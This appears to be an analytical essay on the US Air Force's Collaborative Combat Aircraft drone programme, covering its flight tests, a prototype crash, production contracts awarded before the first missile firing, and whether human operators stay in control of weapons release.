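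The Air Force buys the software that flies the mission from other suppliers, or at least under separate contracts. It owns a common set of technical standards, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, which is meant to let one company's software run on another's aircraft. In February 2026 the service announced in *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* that RTX Collins had begun semi-autonomous flight tests on the General Atomics jet and Shield AI on Anduril's.

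This arrangement lets the Air Force replace poor software without scrapping the aircraft, but it requires more testing. Three suppliers and two airframes make six combinations, and a program that works well on one jet may respond a little late on another with a different engine or different controls. Communication breakdowns between onboard systems and separate autonomy software contributed to the Navy's drone-boat accidents of 2025. A common standard makes such faults less likely, but testers still have to look for them in each combination the Air Force plans to use.

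### First flights and a crash

General Atomics' prototype, the YFQ-42A, first flew on 27 August 2025, and Anduril's YFQ-44A followed in October. The US Department of Defense's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft Takes to Air for Flight Testing* (2025) describes three kinds of testing: company-led development tests, independent evaluations at Edwards Air Force Base in California, and operational assessments by an Experimental Operations Unit at Nellis in Nevada.

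The experimental unit works out how to use the aircraft while engineers are still changing it. In the spring of 2026, its airmen and the test wing at Edwards completed an exercise with the YFQ-44A, flying sorties to refine tactics and procedures, Defence Industry Europe reported. Military users did similar work in the 1990s demonstrations, but they usually had a few aircraft for a short time and no assurance that anyone would buy more. The new unit can influence the design early and keep working with the aircraft as it develops. It still judges the jets as a customer, because it belongs to Air Combat Command, the part of the Air Force that wants them. The Senate Armed Services Committee asked for a report on whether the unit duplicates other testing.

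Its work could be the best source of evidence on predictability, because pilots who fly with the drone week after week learn when it behaves unexpectedly. The Air Force has not said whether or how it measures predictability.

In April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed in California shortly after taking off on a test flight. General Atomics' aircraft were grounded for about six weeks and flew again in May with a software fix, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. The fix suggests that software at least contributed to the crash. Losing a prototype is not surprising in a new programme, and it was far better to find the fault in testing than in a squadron. But a few more weeks of flying could not show whether the software had other faults of the same kind.

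### Production before the first missile

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants Nearly $1 Billion to Start Buying CCAs in 2027* reported that the Air Force still expected in April 2026 to decide on production by 30 September. The service announced its decision on 17 June. Both companies received contracts for development and production at the same time, and the prototypes' successors were named the FQ-42A and FQ-44A. The contracts cover the first three lots. The Air Force wants at least 150 aircraft by the end of the decade, up from the 100 or so in its original plan.

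At that point the YFQ-42A had been flying for less than ten months and the YFQ-44A for about eight, and neither had fired a missile. ASDNews' *CCA Program Progresses Through Deliberate Weapons Integration Testing* (2026) reports that by February the Air Force had started carrying inert weapons on the aircraft to check the structure, the aerodynamics and the fit between weapon and jet. It then checked in a simulated environment that the aircraft carried out operators' commands to the weapon. The first firing came 23 days after the contracts, on 10 July, according to the date on a photograph in the U.S. Air Force's *Test phase* (2026).

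A YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 missile over the Mojave Desert at a target that existed only in software. The missile was inert, an Air Force spokesperson said in Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026). The test showed that a missile could leave the aircraft safely and that the chain of commands worked once. At 90 percent confidence, a single success shows only that the true success rate is at least 10 percent. The test could not show whether the missile would have destroyed a real aircraft, or whether a pilot under attack would have chosen the right target.

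General Atomics' jet has since launched an AIM-120 from its internal bay, as Singsit (2026) reported on 2 December in *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*.

The Air Force had also not chosen its main software. In June it gave six companies contracts: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, RTX Collins and Shield AI. It funded Anduril, Collins and Shield AI for a first six-month phase of competition. After a second phase, it plans to pick one primary supplier by summer 2027. The winner's software must be good enough for the first operational units by then.

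| Decision | Reliability | Predictability | Commander's intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024: two companies to build test aircraft | Neither design had flown | Research flights on the X-62A and XQ-58A, with other software | Training rules imposed on the X-62A's software |
| June 2026: production contracts for both | Less than ten months of flights, one crash, no missile fired | Sorties by the experimental unit, with no published measure | A stated policy that people decide on weapons release |
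| By summer 2027: main software supplier (planned) | Two six-month phases of competition | Feedback from operators | Feedback from operators, and rules on weapons release |

When production began, there was therefore more evidence on reliability than on predictability or intent, and most of it concerned whether the aircraft could fly. Whether the aircraft behave predictably and as intended will depend largely on the software, which has not yet been chosen.

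Under the software contracts, a supplier earns its full licence fee only if the software gives operators what they need, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. The service judges this partly by operators' feedback and by performance in combat. A company whose program keeps surprising pilots could therefore lose money, a penalty that most test rules can't impose. But combat performance can't be measured until the software is in combat, so it is a poor safeguard against the first serious mistake.

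### Which rules apply

The public record does not show which buying route the programme uses. HigherGov's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft*, a third-party summary of the budget papers, lists the acquisition details as unavailable at that level of classification. The June contracts are for "engineering and manufacturing development", the name of the phase after Milestone B on the traditional route for major programmes. That makes the traditional route plausible, but contracts on other routes could use the same term.

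Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether the operational test director oversees the aircraft's tests, because only people with a military or government access card can open the link to the current oversight list, POGO found. The programme is likely to be on the list, since it would be odd to leave out one so large while keeping 152 others under operational test oversight. For fiscal year 2027 the Air Force requested about $2.37 billion for the programme, including $996.5 million to begin buying aircraft, according to Military Times' *From prototypes to production* (2026).

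If the drone programme is legally a major programme, full production has to wait for the initial operational test, but the batch built before then could exceed the usual 10 percent of the purchase. The 150 aircraft planned by the end of the decade would be 15 percent of the eventual fleet of about 1,000, or 30 percent of the 500 the Air Force now wants by 2032. If the test comes late, much of the early fleet could therefore need changes. The alternative test pathway that Congress created in 2025 might let the programme avoid the initial test, but the Air Force has not announced that it is using that pathway.

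### Who decides to fire

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons" and that a human operator keeps command of the aircraft "at all times". In the same release, however, General Dale White, who manages the Pentagon's most important weapon programmes, says the firing is evidence that the aircraft can carry out the steps of an attack "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

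Both statements can be true. The drone is semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09, and exempt from the senior review, if a pilot selects one enemy bomber and approves the shot, even if the drone flies into position and releases the missile by itself. If the "parameters" are only an area of airspace and a type of aircraft, the drone is an autonomous weapon system with no exemption, and its first senior review was due before formal development began.

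Neither the production contract announcement nor the missile test announcement mentions the directive. The Air Force consistently calls the aircraft semi-autonomous, so it presumably considers them exempt, which is a reasonable reading of its stated policy. The classification depends on the Air Force keeping that policy as the software improves, because an update could add an autonomous mode without changing the drone's exterior.

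A promise of human control "at all times" is hardest to keep under jamming. If an enemy cuts the link after the pilot has selected a target but before the drone fires, the drone must either hold its fire or act on an approval the pilot can no longer withdraw. Testers can check which it does by breaking the link at each step of the attack and moving a friendly aircraft into the target's place. The July firing had no real target, so it could not have fully tested this problem.

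Some officials have been less cautious than others. Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, rode in the X-62A in May 2024 and said afterwards that he would trust such software to decide whether to launch weapons. One flight with a safety pilot is weak evidence for that trust. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* quotes Colonel John Cummings, who works on these aircraft at Air Combat Command, as expecting the service to "absolutely expand autonomous systems" when it replaces its MQ-9 surveillance and attack drones. One aim is to have fewer people supervise them. Each supervisor would then have less time to notice that a drone was about to attack the wrong aircraft, although reducing the number of supervisors would not by itself make the drones autonomous weapons.

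### The case for moving early

In May 2026 the Air Force had 1,098 crewed fighters, below the legal minimum of 1,145, and some analysts expect China to have about 1,000 J-20 stealth fighters by 2030, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Air Force Fighter Force Structure* (2026). The drones do not count towards that minimum, and the service says it wants them to supplement crewed fighters, not replace them. But they could carry more missiles into a fight without putting more pilots at risk. Their price is classified, but Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the purchase, says it is at or below the goal of a third of an F-35's price, or roughly $30 million.

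Helfrich argues that awarding the contracts four months early shows that both aircraft were mature. His argument is partly circular, because the Air Force set its own schedule and judged its own readiness. His better evidence is how the companies built the prototypes. Anduril says it used its production tools and methods on them, so flight tests should reveal faults that the production aircraft would share. Global Hawk's buyers had no such assurance, because after the demonstration the Air Force switched to a larger aircraft that nobody had built.

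Some officials now go further and question the usual measures of success. "Cost, schedule, performance…are no longer the metrics anymore", Colonel Alec Spencer said, as quoted in Aerospace America's *Air Force pushes Collaborative Combat Aircraft from concept to combat readiness* (2026). He wants to judge programmes by what they achieve in a mission. That standard would suit operational tests, which exist to measure missions, much better than production decisions taken before those tests. Spencer's own office still has to measure performance, because it certifies whether aircraft can safely carry and release weapons.

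The testing office has moved towards the service's approach. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), DOT&E says it wants to "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the separation between contractors' tests, developmental tests and operational tests. On that view, the experimental unit's sorties are already operational evidence, and the production decision was not as far ahead of testing as the dates suggest. The argument holds if testers outside the programme can see the data and ask for harder test conditions. Otherwise, combining the tests mainly gives the programme more influence over how it is tested.

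The auditors object to the general practice, not to this programme in particular. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) has no separate entry for the new jets. It found that 18 of 40 programmes had entered the middle tier between 2018 and 2025 with immature technologies, and that the programmes it reviewed were ending without a capability ready to field. In June 2026 GAO cited an Army headset for close combat as an example. The Army produced nearly 10,000 of the first two versions, which do not meet soldiers' needs and will go into storage.

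The comparison with the headset is only partly fair. GAO recommends that programmes start with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately, and the Air Force has come quite close to the second option by splitting the software from the airframe. If the airframe flies well, the software can be improved later. But the jets are of limited use until the software is ready, so the Air Force can still end up with many aircraft that cannot do the job it bought them for.

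On balance, the June decision was defensible for the airframes but early for the weapon. The Air Force could have waited 23 days for the first missile firing, and until its original September deadline for several more, with little delay to a schedule that runs to the end of the decade. It then expanded its plans faster than it gathered evidence. In September it named the two jets Vengeance and Fury (Stassis, 2026, *Vengeance and Fury*) and set a goal of at least 500 by 2032 (Trevithick, 2026, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*). The software that will fly them was still in the first phase of its competition.

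### What carries over to small drones

A $30 million jet costs as much as 6,000 of the $5,000 attack drones in the first Gauntlet. That price justifies a test wing and an experimental unit, and it gives the Air Force a strong reason to find faults before they destroy an aircraft. Unlike most attack drones, the jets also return, so engineers can study the recordings from a flight that went wrong.

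Small drone companies could easily follow the same order of weapons tests. A company can fly with a dummy warhead, then check that the drone obeys every command to arm, attack and break off, and only then use explosives. Because its drones are cheap, it could repeat each step far more often than the Air Force can fire missiles. The Gauntlet programme already does some of this through its warhead safety reviews. The separate software contracts also point to a risk for small drones, which often combine parts and programs from several companies. Nobody may have tested the particular combination that a unit receives.

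Even many successful missile shots by Vengeance or Fury would not show how often a small drone that finds its own target would pick the wrong one. In the Air Force's plan, a trained fighter pilot approves each shot the jets take, and their missile, the AIM-120, has been in use since the 1990s. The small drone has no pilot approving its shots and no missile with that record. Over a town, its camera has to tell launchers from fuel trucks among traffic and smoke.
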